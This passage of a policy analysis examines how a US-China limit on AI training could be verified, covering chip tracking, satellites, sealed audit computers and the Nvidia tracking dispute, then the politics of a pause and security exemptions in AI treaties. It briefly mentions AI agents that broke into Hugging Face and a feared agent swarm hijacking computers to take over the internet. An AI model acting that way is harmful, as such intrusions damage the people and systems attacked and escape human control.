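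| Purpose of the operations | Training code, data and weights | Very high: these are the lab's main secrets |

Small errors in these figures matter. If the lab reported running its chips at 40 per cent of full speed but achieved 50, it would have about 7.8 × 10²⁴ spare operations over the 90 days, enough for seven secret training runs at the strictest cap. An inspector therefore has to know how efficiently the lab could run its chips, as well as the efficiency it reports.

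### What each method detects and exposes

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's job into four tasks:

- confirm that declared work happened as the lab described it
- confirm that this work obeyed the rules
- confirm that declared data centres did no large undeclared work
- confirm that nobody has a large undeclared data centre

A country that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of the four tasks inspectors did worst, so doing the other three well would not help much. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A complete version of any layer could in principle cover all four tasks. The last three layers,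 which rely on people, could offer some assurance fairly soon. A determined state could probably get around the first three, which are technical, until engineers have done much more work on them.

The table combines these layers with simpler methods, some of which governments already use to enforce export controls.

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
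| Tracking new chips from the factory | Chips that never reach a declared site | Customers and production volumes | Partly in use | Older chips with no known owner; smuggling |
| Location checks over the network | Chips that are not where their owner says | Roughly where each chip is | Early products | Manipulated signals; chips in storage |
| Satellites | Large undeclared data centres | Little that a rival cannot already see | Ready for large sites | Small or disguised buildings |
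| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | How hard a site is working | Ready where utilities cooperate | Factories and other sites with similar demand |
| Declarations of training runs | Nothing alone, but they give inspectors a claim to test | Plans, and perhaps code and weights | Simple to start | Lies and omissions |
| Repeating parts of a training run | A false account of the run | Data, code and weights, unless the check is sealed | In research | A separate run that the lab never declared |
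| Security features in chips | Forbidden or undeclared programs | Potentially everything the chip does | On sale, but probably not secure enough | Hacking; a manufacturer that one side distrusts |
| Traffic recorders and power sensors | Work that does not match a declaration | Patterns of activity, or the traffic itself | Mostly designs | Tampering; measurement error |
| On-site inspections | Missing, extra or fake chips | Layout, security and staff of the site | Established | Staged equipment |
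| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever the witness reveals | Ready to set up | Loyalty, fear, or too few witnesses |

### Counting and locating chips

New chips are the easiest to count. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes almost all of those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think governments could track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, or stop production if they could not track them. An agreement with China would have to cover Chinese factories too. Monitoring those factories would show Washington how well its export controls were working, which Beijing may not want to reveal.

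Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Someone who gathered a million chips like those in the example and ran them equally well could finish the 90-day training run in less than a day, but the missing chips probably belong to many owners.

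Inspectors could check where a chip is by measuring how long it takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. The chip replies with a code that only it can produce. Signals travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds should be no more than 400 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. An owner could delay the reply to blur the location, or use unusually fast connections to make the chip seem to be elsewhere. The method also cannot locate a chip that is still in a warehouse.

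Another proposal is to choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. Inspectors would not have to enter the data centre, so they would learn very little else. Avellar and Grunewald designed this for American export controls, but a treaty would need a more neutral collection point.

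Visits are more thorough, but inspectors can still be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work and to confirm who is showing them around.

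### Watching from outside

About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

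These smaller sites matter if the cap is strict. At the speed in the earlier example, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, and 100 chips would take about ten months. Satellites would be much more useful for enforcing a cap of 10²⁷, because even 100,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach it.

Electricity records can narrow the search, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state that tried hard to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They relied on public research, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Those agencies would still have to decide whether to reveal how they found a site when they accused its owner of cheating.

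### Checking a model without seeing it

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips computed. A lab could prove this by handing over its code, data and weights, but that would give its rival the model. Privacy-preserving checks are meant to answer a narrow question, such as whether a training run stayed below the cap, without revealing the rest.

In one such check, the lab regularly saves copies of the model during training and gives the inspector a short code, or digital fingerprint, calculated from each copy. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the code, but any change to the saved copy would produce a different code, so the lab cannot secretly alter the record later. The inspector then chooses a few stretches of training at random and has a computer repeat them to see whether each saved copy leads to the next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)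 describes this method and several related ones.

The inspector would have to repeat only a small part of the work. If the lab had faked 5 per cent of the stretches, a random sample of 50 would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one fake. If the whole run consisted of 10,000 stretches and used 10,000 chips for 90 days, repeating the sample would take about as much computing as 50 chips could do in the same time. The lab might try to design data that passed the test, however, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such data as an unsolved problem.

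The repeated calculation could run on a sealed computer. Both governments would examine the machine and its program beforehand. The lab would then load its encrypted files, and the machine would output only "pass" or "fail". Some commercial chips already offer a version of this, known as confidential computing. The chip decrypts the files only for an approved program and signs the result to show where it came from. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technique with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

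If such a machine worked, it would raise the chance of catching a cheat without revealing much more to the rival, which is what Coe and Vaynman's two requirements call for. But the two governments would have to agree on who builds it. China might suspect that an American machine was copying its models, and the United States might suspect that a Chinese one always reported "pass". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic into and out of a group of AI chips without requiring either side to trust the other's processors. The design is still an outline, and the device could not find undeclared chips.

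Training a frontier model takes many employees, and one of them might report a secret run that monitoring equipment missed. Baker and colleagues suggest private reporting channels with a narrow scope, so that a witness could report a violation without publishing the lab's secrets. Each government would also have to promise not to treat such a report as spying, which would be difficult for countries that now prosecute people for passing AI secrets abroad.

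### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

In May 2025, members of Congress trying to stop chip smuggling to China introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company sold there. According to China Daily (2025), the regulator cited the American calls for "tracking and positioning" functions and American experts' statements that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies had matured. The regulator spoke of "vulnerabilities and backdoors", meaning hidden ways into a system, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators said officials could investigate other American chips in the same way.

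Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone "a remote way to access or control them", Fortune (2025) reported. The following week it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese. The company also urged American policymakers to drop their plans for tracking and shutdown features, which it called a gift to hackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. It was trying to reassure Beijing about its existing chips and dissuade Washington from changing future ones.

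The Chinese regulator's public case relied on what American politicians wanted and what American experts thought possible, and it did not identify any backdoor found in an H20. But later events supported part of its suspicion. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a chip-monitoring tool that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had told him privately they could build the tracking it required. The industry association to which Nvidia belongs had called the requirement "potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that Nvidia never put its view in writing.

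On 30 November, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records feed into audits by the US Commerce Department. Congress was about to question Nvidia over reports that its best chips had reached China.

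A chip can verify its location by answering a message from a server, without giving anyone the power to disable it. But a Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm that this is all the chip does, and an update that adds a location check could add something else. The worry about shutdowns is also reasonable because four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches. In a crisis over Taiwan, an American ability to turn off Chinese data centres would be a means of sabotage, and Beijing would not care that it was designed to enforce a treaty.

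The American system is also one-sided, because American companies make the chips, an American company collects the records and an American agency audits them. Beijing might find location checks easier to accept if both countries ran the servers, the same rules applied to Chinese-made chips, and the chips could report their position but not be shut down remotely. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with checks that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

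Even an accurate location check would show only where a chip is, not who is renting it. The Commerce Department's November rules on chips in overseas data centres are meant to close that gap, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. A training cap would face the same problem, because an inspector who found every chip where it should be would still need the data centre's customer records to know whose model the chips were training.

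### Better algorithms and smaller models

A cap on operations limits what a model can do only as long as better models need more computing. Suppose better algorithms each year halved the operations needed for a given level of ability. After five years, a lab could match the model from the earlier example with about 9.7 × 10²³ operations, just below the strictest proposed cap. It would need about 310 of the same chips for 90 days, too few for satellites to find reliably. Faster chips would shrink the site further, and new methods that need less communication between chips could let a lab spread the work over many ordinary buildings.

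Small models can also have abilities that took much more computing to create. A lab can distil a large model into a small one, or download an open-weight model and improve it. If inspectors counted only the operations that the lab itself used, they would miss most of the computing behind the result. The strictest proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison therefore caps further training of an existing model separately, at 10²³ operations. The 10,000 chips in the example would reach that cap in about seven hours.

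Governments could keep lowering the cap, but inspectors would then have to enter more companies and universities, and each country would expose more of its research. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of a treaty do. Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit on computing could hold back a given AI ability indefinitely. They would use the time such a limit gains to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others catch up.

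A treaty could also limit research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to enforce such a rule when a lab might run forbidden experiments on a few hidden chips and then use the results in a large, monitored training run. An automated reviewer would check the lab's training code for methods not already known, so no foreign inspector would have to see the code. But new training methods are among a lab's most valuable secrets, and even a report of only "unknown method" would reveal to a rival that the lab had discovered something.

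## Whether rivals can agree to slow down

Even perfect inspections would help only if both governments wanted a limit, and in the autumn of 2026 neither did. President Trump thought slowing down would give China the lead. Chinese officials thought the American executives who proposed a slowdown wanted to hold China back. Part of the AI industry disagreed with both governments, and a smaller group wanted a treaty to stop the most dangerous work.

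### Washington: a slowdown helps China

Trump has repeatedly said that whichever country leads in AI "wins", and that regulating AI could let China overtake the United States, ABC News reported. Two days after an American lab chief called for a slowdown in September, Trump wrote on social media, "We are leading China, and all others."

Bessent had made the same case to the Economic Club of New York in June. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he said a Chinese lead was a greater risk than unsafe AI or lost jobs. He added that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". If he is right, a country that slows down also weakens its position in the talks.

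Critics answer that the United States can adopt safety measures without losing its lead. The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reviews typical proposals for American labs, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model could help build biological weapons. All of them cost little compared with a training run. That low cost is an argument for safety rules, and the administration has accepted some voluntary ones. It does not support a pause, because a pause would delay the labs.

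A more serious problem for the administration is that a lead does not protect against an accident at home. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were American. Bessent replied that leading labs are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but this addresses only an attack by China and not a failure in those labs.

Even a country that wins the race might have to negotiate later. *Contain and verify*, by a former OpenAI researcher, points out that China could still build a dangerous system after the United States had safely built its own. Washington would then have to stop China or reach an agreement with it.

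### Amodei: slow down, but keep the chips

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, twelve days before Xi's talks at the White House. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

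Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
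- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He wanted labs to take enough time to make each model safe, but did not ask them to stop training. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

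Amodei also urged the United States to slow China down by denying it advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and by acting against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Yet he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed his essay, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

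Anthropic stands to gain from much of this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed rules for everyone. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Outside evaluators partly address this concern because they could report any lab that broke its promises, including Anthropic, but they would not decide how fast the industry should go.

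Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticizes the plan from the opposite side. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate, partly because the pause would show Beijing that it was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China.

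Amodei's reply depends on how hard the safety problem is, and neither man can yet prove his estimate. If one or two extra years are enough, the United States might get much of that time from its lead over China. If researchers need a decade, they cannot get it without China's cooperation.

Amodei's view of a full pause has been unclear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A week later, Betz reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) that Amodei would support a pause if it were verifiable and included China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted such a pause would last and preferred national rules, chip controls and limits on distillation.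 The December remarks are milder, but he still seems to think a joint pause is unlikely, even if he would accept one in principle.

### Beijing: control without containment

Chinese officials answered the September essay within two days. The foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody. Stan reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony". The Global Times, a state newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook".

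This treated a businessman's essay almost as if it were American policy, although Trump had rejected its main proposal. But the chip controls Amodei defended are American policy, so Beijing had grounds to connect the two. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open models.

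Xi wants AI to stay under human control, and his foreign ministry has called on the two countries to develop it together. A limit that applied equally to both might fit Beijing's position, but one that left China permanently behind would not.

American sceptics object that the principle of human control is easy to endorse because it does not stop anyone from building anything. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) doubts that any guardrail Washington cannot verify or enforce would meaningfully constrain China. Beijing can reply that the United States has not offered to limit its own models either. It can also ask why China, as the weaker country, should promise restraint while the stronger one restricts China's access to chips.

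Beijing could change its mind. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think that its refusal reflects current relations with Washington more than a permanent view, and that it may soften if Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models. DeepSeek and Moonshot have already begun holding back some abilities. Three days after the essay was published, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation on AI was growing.

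### A treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and two other MIRI researchers. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted the scale of AI training and banned dangerous research until development could continue safely. People could keep using today's safe applications. The draft assumes that the parties distrust each other, and much of it therefore concerns verification.

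Other proposals are less complete. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each country could build, on the theory that self-improving AI will need enormous additional capacity. One gigawatt would run roughly a million chips like Nvidia's H100, and sites of that size are hard to hide. But a limit on additions would preserve the American advantage in existing data centres, so Beijing would probably ask for a larger allowance. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed only that the September talks begin defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research.

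Critics of a treaty say that AI is too valuable for any great power to give up and that a cheater could gain a decisive advantage. Supporters answer that a race could end with a system that nobody controls, which would give neither country the advantage. An essay from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that under a treaty each country gives up the chance of dominating the other but becomes far less likely to be dominated, and both still get most of AI's economic and medical benefits.

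The supporters' reply is persuasive if superintelligence is both near and hard to control. Even then, it gives neither country a reason to trust the other to keep a treaty, though both would have reason to want one. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent", and in a signed statement nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have asked for tools to pace automated AI research.

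### The lead in months: an illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on theft and detection. A "month" here means a month of progress at the leader's normal speed.

Suppose the leader is 9 months ahead and pauses alone for 6. Its rival keeps working at the same speed and gains another 4 months by stealing research. The leader ends up 1 month behind:

9 − 6 − 4 = −1

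Now suppose both countries agree to pause but the rival cheats. Inspectors catch it after 2 months, and the leader goes back to work at once. Even with the same theft, the leader stays 3 months ahead:

9 − 2 − 4 = 3

More generally:

final lead = L − sU − T

L is the starting lead, U is the number of months the rival works while the leader stands still, s is the rival's speed relative to the leader's normal speed, and T is the progress the rival gains from theft.

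| Case | L | U | s | T | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses alone | 9 | 6 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Leader pauses alone, with better security | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leader pauses alone, rival works at half speed | 9 | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Joint pause, nobody cheats | 9 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Joint pause, inspectors catch cheating after 2 months | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Joint pause, inspectors never catch the cheating | 9 | 6 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
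| Shorter lead, leader pauses alone | 4 | 6 | 1 | 4 | −6 |
| Shorter lead, joint pause, cheating caught after 2 months | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| The same, with better security | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, cutting the rival's gain from theft from 4 months to 1 helps the leader as much as halving the rival's speed. Better security at American labs could therefore achieve some of what Washington now expects from chip controls, and it would offend Beijing less.

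The calculation can also make a pause look worse than it is. If the rival would steal 4 months of progress anyway, a leader that never paused would end up 5 months ahead, not 9. An honest joint pause would then not reduce that lead, and a pause with 2 months of cheating would reduce it by 2 months.

The length of a pause is a poor guide to how much progress a country gives up. Lifland's group estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Amodei has proposed requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, which the group estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A government could therefore announce a long pause that barely slowed its progress, and its rival would have reason to ask exactly which work had stopped.

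### When each side would rather pause

So far the calculation counts only the lead. Suppose a serious accident would hurt both countries equally, wherever it began. Let A be the harm, measured by how many months of lead a government would give up to avoid the accident. A government should then prefer to pause when

A > (months of lead it gives up) ÷ (fall in the chance of an accident)

In this example, the chance of an accident is 10 per cent if both race, 8 per cent if only one works during the six months, and 4 per cent if both really pause. If a joint pause collapses after two months, the chance is 9 per cent. These figures are also invented.

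| Decision | Lead given up | Fall in the chance of an accident | Pausing is better if A is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses alone | 6 months | 10 to 8 per cent | 300 months |
| Leader joins a pause, expecting 2 months of cheating | 2 months | 10 to 9 per cent | 200 months |
| Either joins a pause that both will keep | None | 10 to 4 per cent | 0 |
| Rival joins, though racing would have gained it 3 months | 3 months | 10 to 4 per cent | 50 months |
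| Rival keeps its promise when inspectors would never catch it | 6 months | 8 to 4 per cent | 150 months |
| Rival keeps its promise when inspectors would catch it after 2 months | 2 months | 9 to 4 per cent | 40 months |

Pausing alone makes sense for the side in the lead only if it greatly fears an accident, because most of the danger remains while its rival keeps working. If both sides agree to pause, detecting cheating quickly limits how much the leading side loses. It also gives the rival more reason to pause honestly, since cheating would gain it little ground and bring back most of the risk.

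If both governments put the harm at 100 months, the rival would be better off joining the pause and keeping its promise, as long as inspectors could catch cheating within 2 months. But a leader that expected cheating would refuse to sign, because that expectation alone would raise its threshold to 200 months. The deal would fail because the leader misjudged how much its rival feared an accident.

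If the rival estimated the harm at only 20 months, the suspicion would be correct, because even 2 months of cheating would be worth more to it than the added safety. Smith argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that a slowdown will not work until China is properly scared of AI too. Talks in which each government showed what it feared and why could therefore help make a later pause possible, even if they produced no agreement on training.

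The example leaves out a great deal. Leaders may care more about their standing at home or about Taiwan than about the average result, and they may not believe any percentage their scientists give them. A country that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would also value the last month of its lead far more than the first.

### What the chip controls restrict

Chip controls are meant to reduce s, the rival's speed. American rules bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, but there is an exception for an older Nvidia chip, the H200. According to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each.

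The H200 is about as fast as the H100, so one company's full allowance could finish the training run from the previous section's example in about 12 days instead of 90. All ten allowances together would come to 750,000 chips, a little under 4 per cent of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. But hardly any of these chips arrived. In July an American trade official said there had been very few deliveries to China and Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips.

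The rules Washington tightened just before the Shenzhen summit also cover rented chips in overseas data centres, one of the gaps Amodei had wanted closed. Harding reports that Congress is considering several bills to limit sales of high-end chips and prevent smuggling.

Washington and Beijing have never agreed to negotiate over chip controls. Greer said after the May summit that the controls had not come up, and he kept them out of the September talks, although Beijing reportedly wanted to reopen the subject. The administration treats the controls as a national security matter that it decides alone, while Beijing sees them as the main evidence of Washington's intentions.

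### Leverage, time and trust

In principle, loosening the controls is the best offer Washington could make in return for a Chinese promise to slow down. But Washington has refused to make that offer, and Harding urges Trump to reject any agreement that weakens the controls. If Washington will never lift them, they give Beijing no reason to make concessions.

The blocked H200s also suggest that access to older American chips is worth less to Beijing than Washington may assume. China wants its own chip industry to grow, and relying on American chips would give Washington a way to hurt it later. Harding mentions a similar Chinese worry about Boeing aircraft, which need American support for years after the sale. Beijing might value manufacturing equipment more because it would reduce that dependence, but for the same reason, equipment is what Washington would be least willing to sell.

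Any US leverage will probably shrink. Harding quotes analysts who give the United States "a 24-36 month window" before China's AI industry has enough computing power and begins exporting cheap chips of its own. If they are right, Washington would get more in return for easing the controls in 2027 than in 2029.

The case that controls buy time is stronger. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at about ten times China's, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. The conversion is plausible. If the computing power behind the best models quadrupled every year, a country with a tenth as much would be about 1.7 years behind,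 other things being equal.

Chinese labs are only months behind in what their models can do. Efficient methods, open research and distillation have made up for part of the shortage. By July, Anthropic was warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, according to Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

Extra time improves safety only if someone uses it to do so. Amodei would use part of the lead to make models safer, so the controls fit his plan. The Trump administration wants to keep the lead and continue racing. Under that policy, the controls mostly widen the lead, though they also somewhat delay the point at which a second country has equally dangerous models.

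The damage to trust is harder to measure. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls raise the risk of conflict and undo progress on joint AI safety. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma and making it worse. Beijing's reaction to his essay supports that charge, since Beijing attacked the parts about chips and ignored those about safety and evaluators.

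But the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Xi met Trump three days after the November rules, and the incident channel survived. Chip controls need not prevent an exchange of warnings, because China can take part without accepting a lasting disadvantage. A joint pause would require China to accept one, at least for a while. Beijing would have to stop its labs when Washington had deliberately left them short of hardware, and trust that it would be allowed to catch up later.

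The controls have therefore probably gained the United States some time but little leverage that it is willing to use, and they have made a pause harder to negotiate. Washington could reduce the conflict between these aims without giving up the controls. It might promise not to tighten them during a pause, then ease some of them in stages as inspectors confirmed that Chinese labs were complying. China would have a reason to let the inspectors in, and Washington could stop easing the controls if the inspectors found cheating. Hawks in Congress would still see each stage as a concession to China.

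### How long the American lead is

Estimates of the lead differ partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 months | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro behind the closed models, December 2026 | Raschka |
| 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek's V4 behind the frontier | DeepSeek, cited by Lawfare |
| 4 to 7 months | Open-weight models behind closed ones, July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
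| 1 to 2 years | The value of ten times as much computing power | *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* |
| 2 to 3 years | Time until Chinese AI is no longer short of computing power | Analysts quoted by Harding |

The first three figures compare released models, and American labs may have stronger unreleased ones. The last two concern the hardware behind future models. An official who looks at the models sees a lead that a six-month pause by the United States alone would probably erase, while one who looks at the hardware may think the country could pause and still recover.

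In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib argued that collaboration became the rational American response once DeepSeek's R1 had matched recent American reasoning models. A country with a small lead is unlikely to win decisively, so it has less to lose by agreeing not to race. Bessent drew the opposite conclusion, that a narrower lead is more urgent to defend because China would stop negotiating if it caught up.

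Kimmel's comparison with nuclear weapons supports Goldstein and Salib on this point, since China seems reluctant to accept limits while it is behind. A smaller gap would make a joint pause look less like an attempt to keep China in second place. But it could also frighten Washington into racing harder, as R1 did in 2025, so near-equality may make a deal fairer without making American leaders more willing to sign it.

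A short lead also makes cheating more dangerous. If the United States led by three months and nothing were stolen, two months of a rival's secret work would cut the lead to one month, and four months would put the United States behind. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, a month of secret work will soon produce more progress than it does now. Inspectors would then have to find a hidden project within weeks.

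## Security exceptions in talks among many countries

If the United States and China agreed on a limit to AI, it would affect many countries that had no part in the negotiations. Larger groups of governments have also negotiated AI rules since 2023, usually with one or both powers taking part. For security reasons, governments exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies from these rules, keep rivals out of the talks, or refuse to sign.

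### Rules that exempt armies and spies

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds companies in 27 countries. Article 2 exempts AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. A company that sells an image-recognition program only to an army is therefore exempt, but it has to comply if it also sells the program to the police, because ordinary policing does not count as national security. The EU had limited power to go further because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states.

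The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely. Governments also "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. In practice, a government that claims this second exemption will probably also decide whether it has met the conditions. The United States, Britain and the EU signed in 2024, but Magliveras (2026) reports that no signatory had ratified the treaty by August 2026.

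Newer bodies also exclude military AI. The UN General Assembly limited its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to non-military matters when it set them up in August 2025. Article 3 of the founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) limits the organization to civilian AI.

Governments can also exempt some weapons from rules by defining the regulated category narrowly. Officials have met in Geneva since 2017 to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of these weapons. Most other states wanted to drop it, partly because it might create a loophole for weapons that injure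 people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, which could exclude some that only select and engage them.

In the same talks, American officials argued that human control and judgment help an army obey the law of war but are not themselves legal requirements. An oral promise to Xi of the kind Bessent described after Shenzhen would not change that position. Forty-two states said they were ready to negotiate a new agreement, but the group works by consensus and its mandate ends in 2026.

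Without exemptions, many of these texts would probably not exist, because few governments would let foreign officials or a court examine their targeting systems. But the exemptions exclude the uses of AI that rivals fear most from each other. They are also hard to apply to frontier models, because the same weights can be used to answer a customer's question and to search a foreign network for flaws. The EU can regulate a model that a company sells to the public, but not what an intelligence agency does with it.

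### Who gets into the room

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit in 2023 but left it out of the smaller group that discussed testing. South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, where leaders of ten countries and the EU met without China. Chinese officials joined the ministers' session but did not sign its statement on severe AI risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, which France chaired with India, China signed the joint statement but the United States did not. Both countries endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than 80 other governments and organisations.

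As the hosts included more countries, they changed the focus of the summits. Britain had called its meeting a "safety" summit, while France chose "action" and India "impact", and the later declarations dealt more with access to AI and its economic benefits. This gave poorer countries more of what they wanted. It also made the texts easier for the United States and China to accept, because the New Delhi declaration was voluntary and set no limits on anyone's models.

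The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has moved towards cooperation on AI among fewer countries. France invited AI executives to lunch with the leaders at the June 2026 summit, and Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reported broad agreement to cooperate further. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum to agree on testing standards. One of his colleagues said it would be for democratic countries and would also secure their access to frontier models, according to Ground News' *CEOs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind Call for U.S.-Led AI Coalition*.

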